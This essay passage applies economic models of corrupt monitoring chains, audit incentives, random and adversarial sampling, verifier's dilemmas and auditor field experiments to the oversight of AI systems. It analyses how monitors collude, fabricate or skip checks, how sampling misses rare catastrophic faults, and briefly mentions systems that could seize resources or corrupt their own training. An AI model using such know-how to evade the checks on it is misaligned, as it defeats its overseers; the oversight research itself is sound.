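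If every guardian in the true game might cheat, each one needs another guardian to watch them. Letting one guardian watch several people reduces the number needed, but Hurwicz pointed out that the capacity for guarding can still run out. He still thought casual observation showed that many rules work tolerably well, and he gave several explanations.

Some rules can be enforced without a human guard. A car park can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, and Hurwicz mentions tribes in Washington state that left culprits without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim back. He considered this kind of enforcement the least important of his explanations. Somebody still has to install a device properly and leave it switched on, and it can only respond to something as simple as a car going the wrong way.

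Hurwicz put more weight on people he called *intervenors*, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to discourage it in others. Well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. In Hurwicz's reading, Plato's Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors. Hurwicz believed that intervenors exist, though they may be rare. His solution also requires institutions to recognise them and appoint them to the right posts, and dishonest candidates have a strong incentive to imitate them.

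Voters can serve as the top layer without being especially virtuous. If the police and their elected supervisors are both corrupt, citizens can vote the supervisors out, and the next ones have a selfish reason to keep the police honest. This requires free elections and voters who find out what happened and care enough to act. The overseers of an AI system mostly work inside companies, and the public doesn't elect them or see their files.

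Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. The first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. He wrote that the circle succeeds if being watched is enough to make someone truthful, which is a large assumption. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches them. The three could, for example, agree to split the treasure.

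Hurwicz's last example involved no honest guards. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials had not been elected, but many had ambitions for higher office, and the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz concluded that self-interest can end a chain of dishonest guardians after a finite number of steps. Here, the officials gained more from exposing the scheme than from joining it because someone outside it rewarded exposing corruption with promotion. In a company where promotion depends on the launch date, the same ambition would discourage people from exposing problems.

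Hurwicz did not think any of this always works. He thought prohibition was never effectively enforced, and gave it as a likely example of a rule that a society's preferences made impossible to implement.

### A corrupt supervisor can still help

Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, noticed that earlier models of bribery had left out a second round of bargaining. A policeman who takes a bribe may later be caught, and will then have to bargain again as the one offering the bribe. Mishra (2000), in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, builds on this model to ask whether it helps to hire one corruptible official to catch another.

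Suppose someone can gain 10 by breaking a rule, an officer catches offenders with probability 0.5, and the fine for a reported offence is 30. If the officer reports honestly, the offender pays 15 on average, which is more than the gain, so the offence isn't worth committing. But a corrupt officer can take a bribe instead of reporting the offence. Mishra assumes that the two sides split the benefit of a deal equally, which makes the bribe 15. The offender's expected cost falls to 7.5, and the offence is worth committing again.

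Suppose the employer now pays the officer a reward r for each report. The officer will want a bribe of at least r to keep quiet, and the offender will pay at most f, which is 30 here. If r is below f, they can agree on a bribe, so an officer working alone reports honestly only if r exceeds f.

Next the employer adds a supervisor, who catches the officer's bribe-taking with probability q. If the supervisor reports it, the officer pays a penalty g. The supervisor is also corrupt and always settles for a bribe of g/2. With q at 0.5 and g at 40, an officer who takes a bribe expects to pass on half of 20, or 10. The officer now needs at least r + 10 from the offender, who still won't pay more than 30, so no deal is possible once r is above 20. In general, the officer reports honestly when

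r > f − qg/2.

The supervisor has lowered the necessary reward from 30 to 20 without filing an honest report. The same bargaining extends easily to higher levels. In the table, each added supervisor catches half of the bribes taken one level below, and the threatened penalty is always 40.

| Who is above the officer | Reward needed for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 |
| One corrupt supervisor | 20 |
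| Two corrupt supervisors, one above the other | 17.5 |
| An endless chain of corrupt supervisors | about 16.7 |
| One honest supervisor | 10 |

A third or fourth layer adds little, because it only raises the bribe needed to silence supervisors far removed from the original offence. A single honest supervisor does more good than any number of corrupt ones, so Hurwicz's intervenors are valuable even where an organisation could manage without them.

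An employer who only wants to deter this offender can pay less. Rewards make bribes more expensive, and even without a supervisor, any reward above 10 makes the offence unprofitable. The higher figures matter when the employer needs true reports, such as when a company uses a rater's scores to decide whether a system is safe to release.

The supervisor's threat also has to be believable. Someone must be willing to impose the penalty of 40 if the bargaining fails, and to pay rewards to officers who earned them. Mishra gives this job to a "principal" who has no temptations, so the model still has a trusted top layer, although it has much less to do than a full-time auditor.

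### Invented accusations

Officers in Mishra's model can hide an offence but cannot invent one. Real auditors can do both, and large rewards for reporting make inventing offences more tempting. If the reward is bigger than the fine, an officer could even stage an offence with a friend and share the difference.

In Strulovici's 2021 model, each monitor in a long chain can pay to investigate the one below, or save the cost and accuse them without investigating. The next monitor up can then investigate the accuser. Nobody in the chain has any ethical motive, and any two neighbours can agree to hide what one has discovered about the other.

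The reward for exposing a neighbour must at least equal the penalty the neighbour would suffer, or the two will do better by keeping quiet and sharing the savings. But a high reward encourages false accusations. To prevent those, the penalty for a false accusation must be larger than the reward, since some false accusers will not be caught. The next monitor up must then receive at least that larger penalty as a reward for exposing a false accuser, and must face a still larger penalty for making a false accusation.

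Suppose a false accuser is punished 80 per cent of the time. A monitor with a reward of $1,000 must then risk a penalty of at least $1,250, so the next monitor needs a reward of at least $1,250 and must risk a penalty of about $1,563. The reward is over $9,000 ten layers up and over $800,000 thirty layers up. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, truthful investigation fails everywhere in the chain, because each monitor's reason to investigate depends on the next monitor also investigating.

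Strulovici's result is much more pessimistic than Mishra's, mainly because Mishra's supervisor is assumed to catch half of all bribes and cannot fabricate a charge, while Strulovici's monitors have to be paid to look and can lie in either direction. Strulovici's proof also assumes that neighbours can always make a deal, though Strulovici notes that using several monitors at each level may make collusion harder. An organisation at least weakens this assumption if it picks reviewers at random from distant offices and does not tell them whose work they are reading.

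### Evidence that somebody can check again

*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) presents a separate model without the private deals. In this model, whether selfish checkers can learn the truth depends on whether the evidence runs out.

His example of evidence that does is a doping test with two blood samples. One laboratory tests sample A, and another tests sample B if the first result is positive. Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, because no blood is left. If it gains from a guilty finding, it can report one, and if it has nothing to gain either way, it may as well skip the test and save the cost. Its report therefore doesn't depend on what is in the blood. The first laboratory knows this, so it cannot expect to be rewarded for honesty or caught lying through a truthful result from sample B, and it has no reason to test properly either.

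More samples do not help. Even with 1,000, successful checking would eventually bring the laboratories close to the last one, where honesty fails, and this makes honesty fail at each earlier sample, back to the first. Strulovici proves this for any fixed upper limit on the amount of evidence, even if nobody knows how much is left. The evidence never runs out, because the prospect of running out is enough to stop anyone from looking. Real laboratories seem unlikely to reason through a thousand steps like this, but the problem is realistic with two or three samples.

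A mathematical proof is different because any number of people can read it. Strulovici finds that selfish checkers can be made truthful in this case. Each pays a small cost to examine the evidence, which favors the correct answer more often than not, and then reports publicly. The inquiry continues until the reports make one answer nearly certain. A checker earns a reward if the final answer matches their report and pays a penalty if it doesn't, and surprising reports earn larger rewards.

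Even the last checker has a reason to examine the evidence. Suppose one more report of "sound" would close the inquiry. Reporting "sound" earns a modest reward at once, while reporting "unsound" keeps the inquiry open and earns a large reward if later checkers agree. The checker has to examine the evidence to know which report is the better choice. Whoever closes the inquiry is the last person in the chain, but if that person had falsely reported "unsound", someone else would have checked.

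A stored answer from the medicines system is more like the proof than the blood sample, because reviewers can reread it next year without damaging it. An agent's action in a live computer system may be more like the blood sample if the system has since changed and the logs are incomplete, or if an overseer can edit the logs. Complete records that nobody can alter would then preserve the history and also give today's reviewer a reason to expect that a later reviewer could contradict them.

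The scheme still needs someone honest to pay the rewards, sometimes long after the work is done. Strulovici also considers a central agency that asks several people for independent reports at the same time, and notes that someone must then examine the agency's incentives.

Beliefs about honesty also matter. If everyone believes the second laboratory is honest, the first has a reason to be honest too, even if the belief is mistaken. If nobody believes an honest laboratory, its results cannot keep anyone else honest. Strulovici sees this as one reason why losing trust in institutions does so much damage. For an AI company, this means an auditor's reputation affects the work of people lower down, apart from anything the auditor finds.

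### Auditors who need offences

Mishra's officers have so far had a fixed chance of detecting an offence, but Mishra then lets them decide how hard to look. Looking takes effort, and officers earn money only from offences, through rewards or bribes. If there are no offences, an officer earns nothing and stops looking, and offences become worthwhile again. The model therefore never settles at zero offences.

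In Mishra's worked example, the gain from an offence is 15, the fine is 16, the reward is 8 and the officer's penalty for bribery is 20. If looking as hard as possible costs the officer 4 and the supervisor is corrupt, half of potential offences still go ahead in equilibrium. At that level, an officer who looks as hard as possible expects to earn half of 8, which just covers the cost. The officer catches about 94 per cent of offenders and takes a bribe from roughly 85 per cent of those caught. A higher reward would reduce the share of offences, but no finite reward would eliminate them.

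Mishra compares this hierarchy with two officers of equal rank who both inspect the offender and cannot collude with each other. Paying off one officer no longer guarantees safety, so the offender will offer only about 7.5. The officer prefers the reward of 8, and bribery disappears. But the share of offences going ahead rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because the officers compete for the same rewards, spend less effort in total and need more offences to make that effort worthwhile. An organisation that chooses a second reader over a senior reviewer could thus get more honest reports but more misconduct. Mishra concludes that the better structure depends on how harmful the offence is and how large the rewards and penalties can be. He finds a second layer worth its cost only when the offence is very harmful and the rewards and fines available to the first layer are small.

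Sanyal (1998), in *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration*, concludes that if income tax auditors' rewards depend on the evasion they detect, no hierarchy, however tall, can keep taxpayers truthful in the long run. In the short run, the government needs no hierarchy. This contradicts Sanyal's 1991 claim, made with Gangopadhyay and Goswami, that one level of "superauditors" was enough. Sanyal attributes the difference to long-run effects that the earlier argument had not properly addressed.

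*Income tax evasion and bribe chains* (2000) shows that rewards for detection can produce honest tax returns in a one-off audit, but not when auditors and taxpayers meet repeatedly, even with super-audits.

Mishra's discussion of reputation suggests why repetition matters so much. An auditor whose income depends on offences wants to be seen as lazy and corrupt, because more people will then offend and there will be more to collect. Honest, energetic work this year reduces the auditor's income next year. A supervisor paid the same way wants a steady supply of corrupt auditors, so adding layers to the hierarchy only adds people who would lose money if everyone behaved.

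Sanyal proposes tying auditors' rewards to the tax collected. An auditor paid this way earns the most when everyone declares their full income, and benefits from a reputation for being strict. Taxpayers can then continue to file honest returns regardless of the number of layers, though that number affects the government's net revenue. Sanyal also confirms a finding from Basu and colleagues that a small reward can prevent a large loss through bribes, because each person in a long chain usually gets only a small share of the total.

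An equivalent of tax revenue is hard to find in AI safety. The medicines company could pay its reviewers according to how few patients come to harm, but somebody would have to count the harmed patients, and most of them would never know that an AI answer was the cause. Mishra warns of another difficulty with paying for outcomes. If the regulator can measure only the total pollution from two firms, an inspector can demand a bribe from the clean firm in exchange for a truthful report. An employer could instead pay auditors for the violations they detect and order some violations so that the auditors keep looking, as in a contract that the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012.

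### Paying the auditors of AI companies

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) finds the same problem in a model of a market for private audits of AI companies. An auditor is either high-quality, with expensive tools and staff that catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies in the main example, or low-quality, catching none. Being high-quality leaves the auditor 1 unit worse off. The government wants good audits but cannot tell the two kinds of auditor apart. Companies can, and they choose how safely to work after seeing which kind they have.

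Bova et al. first consider *adversarial incentives*, in which the government pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies. Where good auditing works as a deterrent, companies behave safely as soon as they face a high-quality auditor. That auditor catches nobody, collects no bounty and ends up 1 unit worse off, while a low-quality auditor at least breaks even. Auditors therefore give up on quality, and companies go back to being unsafe. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor who catches nobody never collects it.

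Mishra's model at least held half of the offences in check, but in this one the bounty has almost no effect, because the AI companies can see the quality of the audit in advance and adjust to it perfectly. Mishra's offenders don't know how hard the officer is looking, so some get caught, and the bounties from those cases compensate the officer for the effort. An audit with unpredictable timing and methods should do better than the model implies, though a company that works with an auditor for months will probably learn a good deal about how careful the auditor is.

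Bova et al. recommend *vigilant incentives* instead. The government pays every auditor a fee for each company, and takes the fee back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. With a fee of 1.2, a high-quality auditor of a safe company ends up 0.2 ahead, while a low-quality auditor of an unsafe company ends up with nothing. High-quality auditing is therefore profitable even when there is no unsafe behaviour to catch. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, many auditors became high-quality where competition would otherwise push companies into risks that are bad for society. Some did not, because auditors grew complacent once companies were safe, and unsafe behaviour then returned.

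Someone other than the audited company has to set the auditor's fee. Bova et al. expect that companies left to set it would pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably, a conflict of interest that researchers tried to remove for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The government also has to find out independently which audits failed. Bova et al. acknowledge that it must therefore know the latest AI systems well and be able to monitor the companies itself. Their scheme thus moves the regress up to the government without ending it, though the government's job may be easier than the auditor's, because establishing that an accident has happened is often simpler than predicting one. That advantage disappears when harms stay hidden, and it comes too late for an irreversible disaster.

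Vigilant incentives could also discourage auditors from admitting mistakes. If the government treats an admission like any other discovered failure, an auditor who realises in March that January's audit missed something will lose the fee by admitting it. The model includes neither this situation nor bribes.

### When the checker is honest and wrong

These models suit a checker who knows the truth, or could learn it with effort, and needs an incentive to report it. In many failures of AI oversight, the checker instead lacks the knowledge to spot the error. A rater may read an answer carefully, want to judge it correctly, and still not see that two medicines interact. Paying the rater more for reporting errors will not supply that knowledge and may just produce more reports, including false ones.

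Penalties are worse in one respect, because they can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Mishra considers letting the supervisor also inspect the original offender and treat any offence the officer failed to report as evidence of bribery. This would encourage the officer to try harder, but Mishra points out that when detection is imperfect, it also punishes officers who did their best and missed something. In Bova et al.'s model, high-quality auditors miss 40 per cent of unsafe companies, and to the government each miss looks the same as one by an auditor who never tried. If good auditors lose their fees often enough, some may leave the market, leaving more of it to auditors who expected to lose their fees anyway.

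Mistakes also spread differently from corruption. Bringing a second person into a corrupt deal means approaching and paying them, and they may refuse or report it. But two reviewers trained on the same faulty guideline will make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other. Mishra's corrupt supervisor was useful because the officer feared being found out, but an officer who is sincerely wrong has no such fear and doesn't change what they do.

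Strulovici's more optimistic result for proofs and repeatable experiments is also vulnerable to this, because it assumes that each examination of the evidence is more likely to be right than wrong and that errors are independent. If the reviewers share a blind spot, further checks will make everyone more confident in the wrong answer. And because checkers are rewarded for agreeing with the final verdict, the one rater who notices the dangerous interaction and knows that later reviewers will miss it would lose money by reporting it.

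## The cost and reach of random and adversarial audits

If every layer of auditors re-read everything the layer below had done, each new layer would cost as much as the original work. Auditors avoid this by re-checking a sample. Suppose a company's raters do 100,000 reviews a year, and each layer of auditors re-checks 10 per cent of the work of the layer below it. Five layers would then do 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 re-checks, 11,111 in all. If a re-check costs as much as a review, they add about 11 per cent to the cost of the reviews. The chain stops at the fifth layer because 10 per cent of its work would be less than one re-check.

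More generally, let each layer re-check a share q of the layer below, and let each check cost c times as much as a check one layer down. The total cost, as a multiple of the first layer's cost, is

1 + qc + (qc)² + (qc)³ + … = 1/(1 − qc),

as long as qc is below 1. Even an endless chain would have a finite price. But auditors higher up tend to be more expensive, and the price rises quickly with c. With a 10 per cent sample, the total is 1.11 times the first layer's cost if c is 1, 1.43 times if c is 3, and double if c is 5. If c is 10, every layer costs as much as the raters did, and five layers of auditors make the whole programme six times as expensive.

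So the regress need not make oversight unaffordable, at least while qc stays well below 1. It is less clear what the spending achieves. The whole chain depends on whoever draws the samples, whoever decides who was right when a re-check disagrees with a review, and whoever applies the penalty. These three jobs matter more than the fact that nobody re-checks the single file at the top. A person who controls the sample can keep the worst files out of it, and then all 11,111 re-checks may be done honestly and still find nothing.

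### How rare a check can be

A reviewer who is tempted to skip a file weighs the effort saved against the risk of getting caught. Skipping doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from skipping.

If a reviewer saves $2 of effort by skipping a file, and a re-check catches this 10 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be at least $20 to deter skipping. If the re-checker reads only half of the sampled files and recognises 80 per cent of the skipped ones among them, the chance of detection falls to 4 per cent and the penalty has to be at least $50. The upper layers of oversight see almost none of the reviewer's files, but they give the re-checker a reason to read the sample.

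Under this condition, an employer can halve the number of checks by doubling the penalty. Taken literally, as in Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, it implies that the employer should make almost no checks and impose enormous penalties. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, point out that real firms spend heavily on monitoring and are unwilling or unable to punish that harshly. A firm that hires strangers online can't fine them, so the worst it can do is withhold their pay. Very harsh penalties also shrink the difference in punishment between minor and major offences, as the economist George Stigler noted in 1970, so someone who has already committed a minor offence has less reason to avoid a major one.

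When penalties are capped, it takes a minimum number of checks to make cheating unprofitable. If a reviewer can lose at most $100 and stands to gain $20, the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent. If a bribe is larger than the maximum penalty, no amount of checking is enough. A reviewer who accepts $50,000 to approve a dangerous release and loses $40,000 in wages still gains $10,000, even if detection is certain.

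Penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, such as the rater's failure to see that two medicines interact. A random audit can still measure how often such mistakes happen, so that the company can retrain the rater or correct the guideline. But these fixes come too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

### What a sample misses

If a share r of the files is faulty and an auditor picks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty file is

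1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1 file in 100 is faulty, a random sample of 100 files has about a 63 per cent chance of including a faulty one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. Statisticians use the same reasoning in the *rule of three*. After n checks without a fault, one can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below roughly 3/n. Three hundred clean checks bound the rate near 1 per cent, and do so about as well for ten million files as for 100,000. Small samples are therefore enough to detect common faults, but bounding the rate at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks.

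These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faulty file they check. An auditor who notices only half of them can conclude from 300 clean checks that the fault rate is below about 2 per cent, but only if somebody has measured that detection rate. If the auditor never notices a certain kind of fault, no number of clean checks is evidence that it is rare.

Sampling works worst when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If only one of the 100,000 answers would cause one, a 10 per cent sample misses it nine times in ten. Adding layers doesn't help, because the second layer draws its files from those the first layer re-checked. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that answer, somebody has to read 95 per cent of the files.

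### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification, uses a similar distinction to divide the whole problem of alignment. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation isn't low-stakes if the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. He calls the rest of the problem handling catastrophes, and admits that he doesn't know quite how to formulate it.

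When stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every tricky case. The system may behave badly at first in a new situation, but they keep training it on the decisions that arise, and it adapts before the damage adds up. Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the retraining delay, measured in decisions, and T is the number of decisions so far.

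Suppose one decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound on total loss is $10,000 after 10,000 decisions and $100,000 after a million, so the bound on the average loss falls from $1 to 10 cents per decision and keeps falling. If one decision can cost a billion dollars, the bound is too large to be reassuring for any realistic number of decisions. The bound is proven only for a simple class of training problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

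The argument starts from a perfect measure of how good each decision was. Christiano says that nobody can hope to compute this exactly, and that the real aim has to be more modest. Low stakes allow a random audit to use a smaller sample, but whoever determines the truth must still judge the sampled files correctly. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong if the situation deteriorates in a thousand small steps that humans cannot understand. An auditor who doesn't understand those steps could sample many of them and approve every one.

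The stakes also depend on whose losses are counted, since one wrong answer in 100,000 may be a small loss to the medicines company but fatal to a patient.

### Paying a monitor to catch known faults

When faults are rare, an auditor who waits for them to turn up may have little reason to look, as was the case with Mishra's officers. An *adversarial audit* creates some of the faults on purpose. Rahman's economics paper *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; journal version 2012) introduces the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one every night without counting. If the bonus is for reporting no mismatch, he will report none, again without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason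 to count either.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money out of the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

In a second example, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday, and checking on him costs Robinson $1 of effort. The principal, who designs the contract, secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk the rest of the time. Robinson earns 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting that Friday worked, 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting that he shirked, and nothing for a wrong report.

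If Friday has orders to work 90 per cent of the time, the two payments are $1.11 and $10. Robinson expects to earn $2 by looking, or $1 after subtracting $1 for the effort. If he doesn't look and always reports "worked", or always reports "shirked", he also earns $1 on average. Slightly higher payments would therefore make looking the better choice.

The principal can make the planted shirking as rare as he likes, but the rarer it is, the more he has to pay for catching it, without limit. The payment is $100 if Friday shirks 1 per cent of the time and $1,000 if he shirks 0.1 per cent of the time. A principal who can't pay more than $50 for a report has to waste at least 2 per cent of Friday's working time under this contract. Friday can't be kept working all the time, because Robinson would then stop looking and Friday would stop working. Rahman suggests that a harmless instruction, such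 as telling Friday to change the colour of his socks, could replace the shirking. For capped payments in general, Rahman proves a more exact version of the deterrence condition, in which the gain from misbehaving can't exceed the cap multiplied by how much the misbehaviour changes the pattern of reports.

The regress remains, since Bob might find a lazier way of counting, and then a lazier way still. Rahman answers that if a shortcut changes Bob's reports in some situation, Ann can bring about that situation and make the shortcut unprofitable. If it never changes them, Ann still learns everything she would have learned from the careful count, so nobody needs to prevent it. Bob has a finite number of ways to count, so the series of shortcuts has to end.

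I would put most weight on the word "never" there,

 because the model gives the principal a complete list of what can go wrong. A shortcut that catches every fault Ann knows how to create, but misses a kind of theft she has never thought of, would look harmless to her and would not be.

Under the contract, Bob also loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when a waiter stole and Ann took nothing. He will probably report it anyway, because he can't tell the waiter's theft from one of Ann's. A monitor who could tell them apart would do better not to report the waiter's. Ann could promise to pay for reports of real thefts too, but then someone would have to verify that the thefts happened.

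Rahman acknowledges that collusion is a weakness. Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were, and then neither has to make any effort. A different payment scheme can remove Friday's reason to reveal his instructions for free, but with only two people, no contract stops Robinson from paying him to reveal them. Rahman says adding a second worker makes collusion-proof incentives possible.

Unlike the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's solution, the monitor in this model doesn't own the business. Rahman argues that an owner-monitor would do worse, because the owner would have to pay Friday after the work was done and so would never confirm the work. In a version with two workers, all payments are between the workers and Robinson and add up to zero, so the principal gains nothing by lying about the instructions. Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the principal. This is one of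 the neater ways to end the regress, though a principal with nothing at stake also loses nothing by accepting a bribe from someone outside the contract.

### When the employer can hide results

Rahman assumes the principal keeps to the contract. Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, consider what happens if workers can't rely on that. In their example, a website hires people online to flag objectionable images. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents of effort, and 5 per cent of images are objectionable. The site sends some images to a second worker and compares the answers, but a worker who approves everything without looking will agree with an honest colleague 95 per cent of the time.

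First suppose the site can commit to revealing the second worker's answer truthfully. It then does best to pay only when a second worker has checked the image and agreed. If it checks 1 image in 100, a confirmed flag earns $40, a confirmed approval earns about $2.11, and everything else earns nothing. The average pay is 4 cents an image, and it would be the same if the site checked one image in a million, because the payments for confirmed answers would grow as checks became rarer. The site therefore spends least when checks are vanishingly rare.

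A site that owes a worker $40 after a check has an incentive to claim that no check took place. Bohren and Kravitz consider a site that can hide the second answer but can't forge one. Workers won't believe a promise to pay more after a check, so the site has to pay the same when there was no check as when the answers matched. This makes guessing safer, so the site has to check more often or pay more to discourage it.

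The 2013 version of the paper shows how much this costs when workers review ten images at a time for a single flat wage. If workers can rely on the site's promise, it pays about 5 cents an image and sends almost no images to a second worker. If they can't, it pays just under 10 cents an image, and the paper's assumptions imply that it sends about four in five to a second worker.

The cost of the lower layers therefore depends on how credible the top layer is. These workers check each other and have no hierarchy, so the figures don't carry over directly to a chain of auditors. But if rare checks only work when people believe in the rewards, the share q in the cost series can't be chosen freely. With c at 1, a chain that re-checks 1 per cent at each layer costs 1.01 times as much as the first layer alone, and one that re-checks 80 per cent costs five times as much. An employer might save money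 by paying an outsider to hold the wages and publish which files were in the sample, but everybody would then have to trust the outsider.

Bohren and Kravitz also compare mutual checking with the use of test images, whose correct answers the site already has. Suppose two workers each review ten images. If two of each worker's images are tests, the site gets answers for 16 new images. If the workers share two images instead, it gets answers for 18 for the same wages. But mutual checking has another stable outcome, in which workers approve every image without looking and get paid because they agree. Including a few test images removes that outcome, so even workers who check each other as equals need someone who already knows some of the answers.

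### The verifier's dilemma

The same problem occurs in outsourced computing in an unusually pure form. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain without a central authority. On Bitcoin and Ethereum in the 2010s, participants called miners raced each other for newly created coins, and they were also supposed to check each other's entries for free. When checking took real effort, miners who did it fell behind. Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and colleagues named this the *verifier's dilemma* in 2015, and that same year it contributed to a fault that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network.

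Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state a general version of the problem. If a system is secure, nobody cheats. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a checker does best by reporting "success" without looking. But if no checker looks, the system isn't secure. They prove that when honest work always passes and checkers can report only success or failure, no scheme of rewards and penalties can make consistent honesty the best choice for both sides.

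As with Mishra's officers, larger rewards for catching cheats can reduce cheating but not end it, even without bribery. If a check costs $1 and catching a cheat earns $100, checking is worthwhile only while at least 1 per cent of the work is dishonest.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes a system called TrueBit. The paper rejects paying people just to check, since they would have no reason to check properly. It also rejects paying them only for the errors they find, since nobody would look if they expected to find none. TrueBit pays for errors and makes sure that there are some. In about one in 1,000 tasks, chosen at random, it requires the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and a checker who reports this *forced error* wins a jackpot. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000.

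Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that checking would cost between 5 and 50 times as much as the task itself. The chain at the start of this section added only 11 per cent, assuming that auditors do the work assigned to them. Much of the difference arises because TrueBit has no trusted auditors and must attract at least one anonymous stranger to every task, with pay that arrives rarely and may be split among several winners.

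The jackpots create a new reason to cheat. Someone could submit a wrong answer under one name and report it under another. With a deposit of 10 units and an expected jackpot of 1,000, this would earn 990 for no useful work, so TrueBit requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Someone assigned a forced error might also tell a friend, who could report it and collect the jackpot. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the system's "Achilles' heel".

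If the two sides disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single step of the computation, much as the debaters did with the count of primes. The Ethereum miners then compute that step and decide who was right. TrueBit assumes that the miners always do this correctly, so it still has a trusted top layer, though that layer only has to compute one step per dispute.

Other schemes require trust in different parties. In *Verde* (2025), a client gives the same machine learning task to several providers and gets the right result if at least one is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought even that was too much to assume in a large public system, where honest checking costs money. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) assumes that the verifier is honest. Zhao and colleagues combine planted cases with payments that depend on how checkers' reports compare, so no one has to know the truth about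 every case. They guarantee that honesty is a checker's best choice if all the other checkers are honest, and they extend this guarantee to cover some collusion and malice.

A cryptographic proof that anyone can check quickly can remove the need to trust whoever did the computation. According to *Game of Coding* (2026), producing the proof can take more computing than the task itself, even for tasks of moderate size. *Verde* cites a proof time of over a minute for one pass through a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

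Re-running a sample of the work is cheaper, provided the second run gives exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a dishonest operator could hide changes behind these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the sources of the differences and predicts a language model's outputs exactly, to the last bit, on four types of Nvidia chip. The verifier has to know details of the hardware and software. An auditor can then determine whether the company ran the computation it says it ran in a sampled case, without relying on anyone's judgement. Re-running the model can't show whether its answer about the two medicines was safe, because it will only produce the same answer.

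## Field experiments that audited the auditors

Re-running a computation requires no judgement, but most auditing depends on people who may be lazy, short of money or friendly with the client. Economists have run field experiments to test whether closer checks change how such people work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most relevant one, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers checked the pollution auditors as well as the factories.

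### Buying a clean report

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution every year. The auditor visits three times, takes samples, and sends a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the board had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row.

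Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report for the study's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business. They said they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

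### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen control group of 240 plants kept the old system. For the treatment group of 233, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, was enough to cover real measurements and leave a small profit. Control plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average.

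In the treatment group, engineering colleges also *back-checked* a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. A back-check is an unannounced repeat of part of an auditor's work by someone else. College staff measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor's score was the average gap between their readings and the college's, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings varied. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so an auditor who read half a standard deviation low on every water pollutant and the same amount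 high on every air pollutant would have scored as well as one who matched the college exactly.

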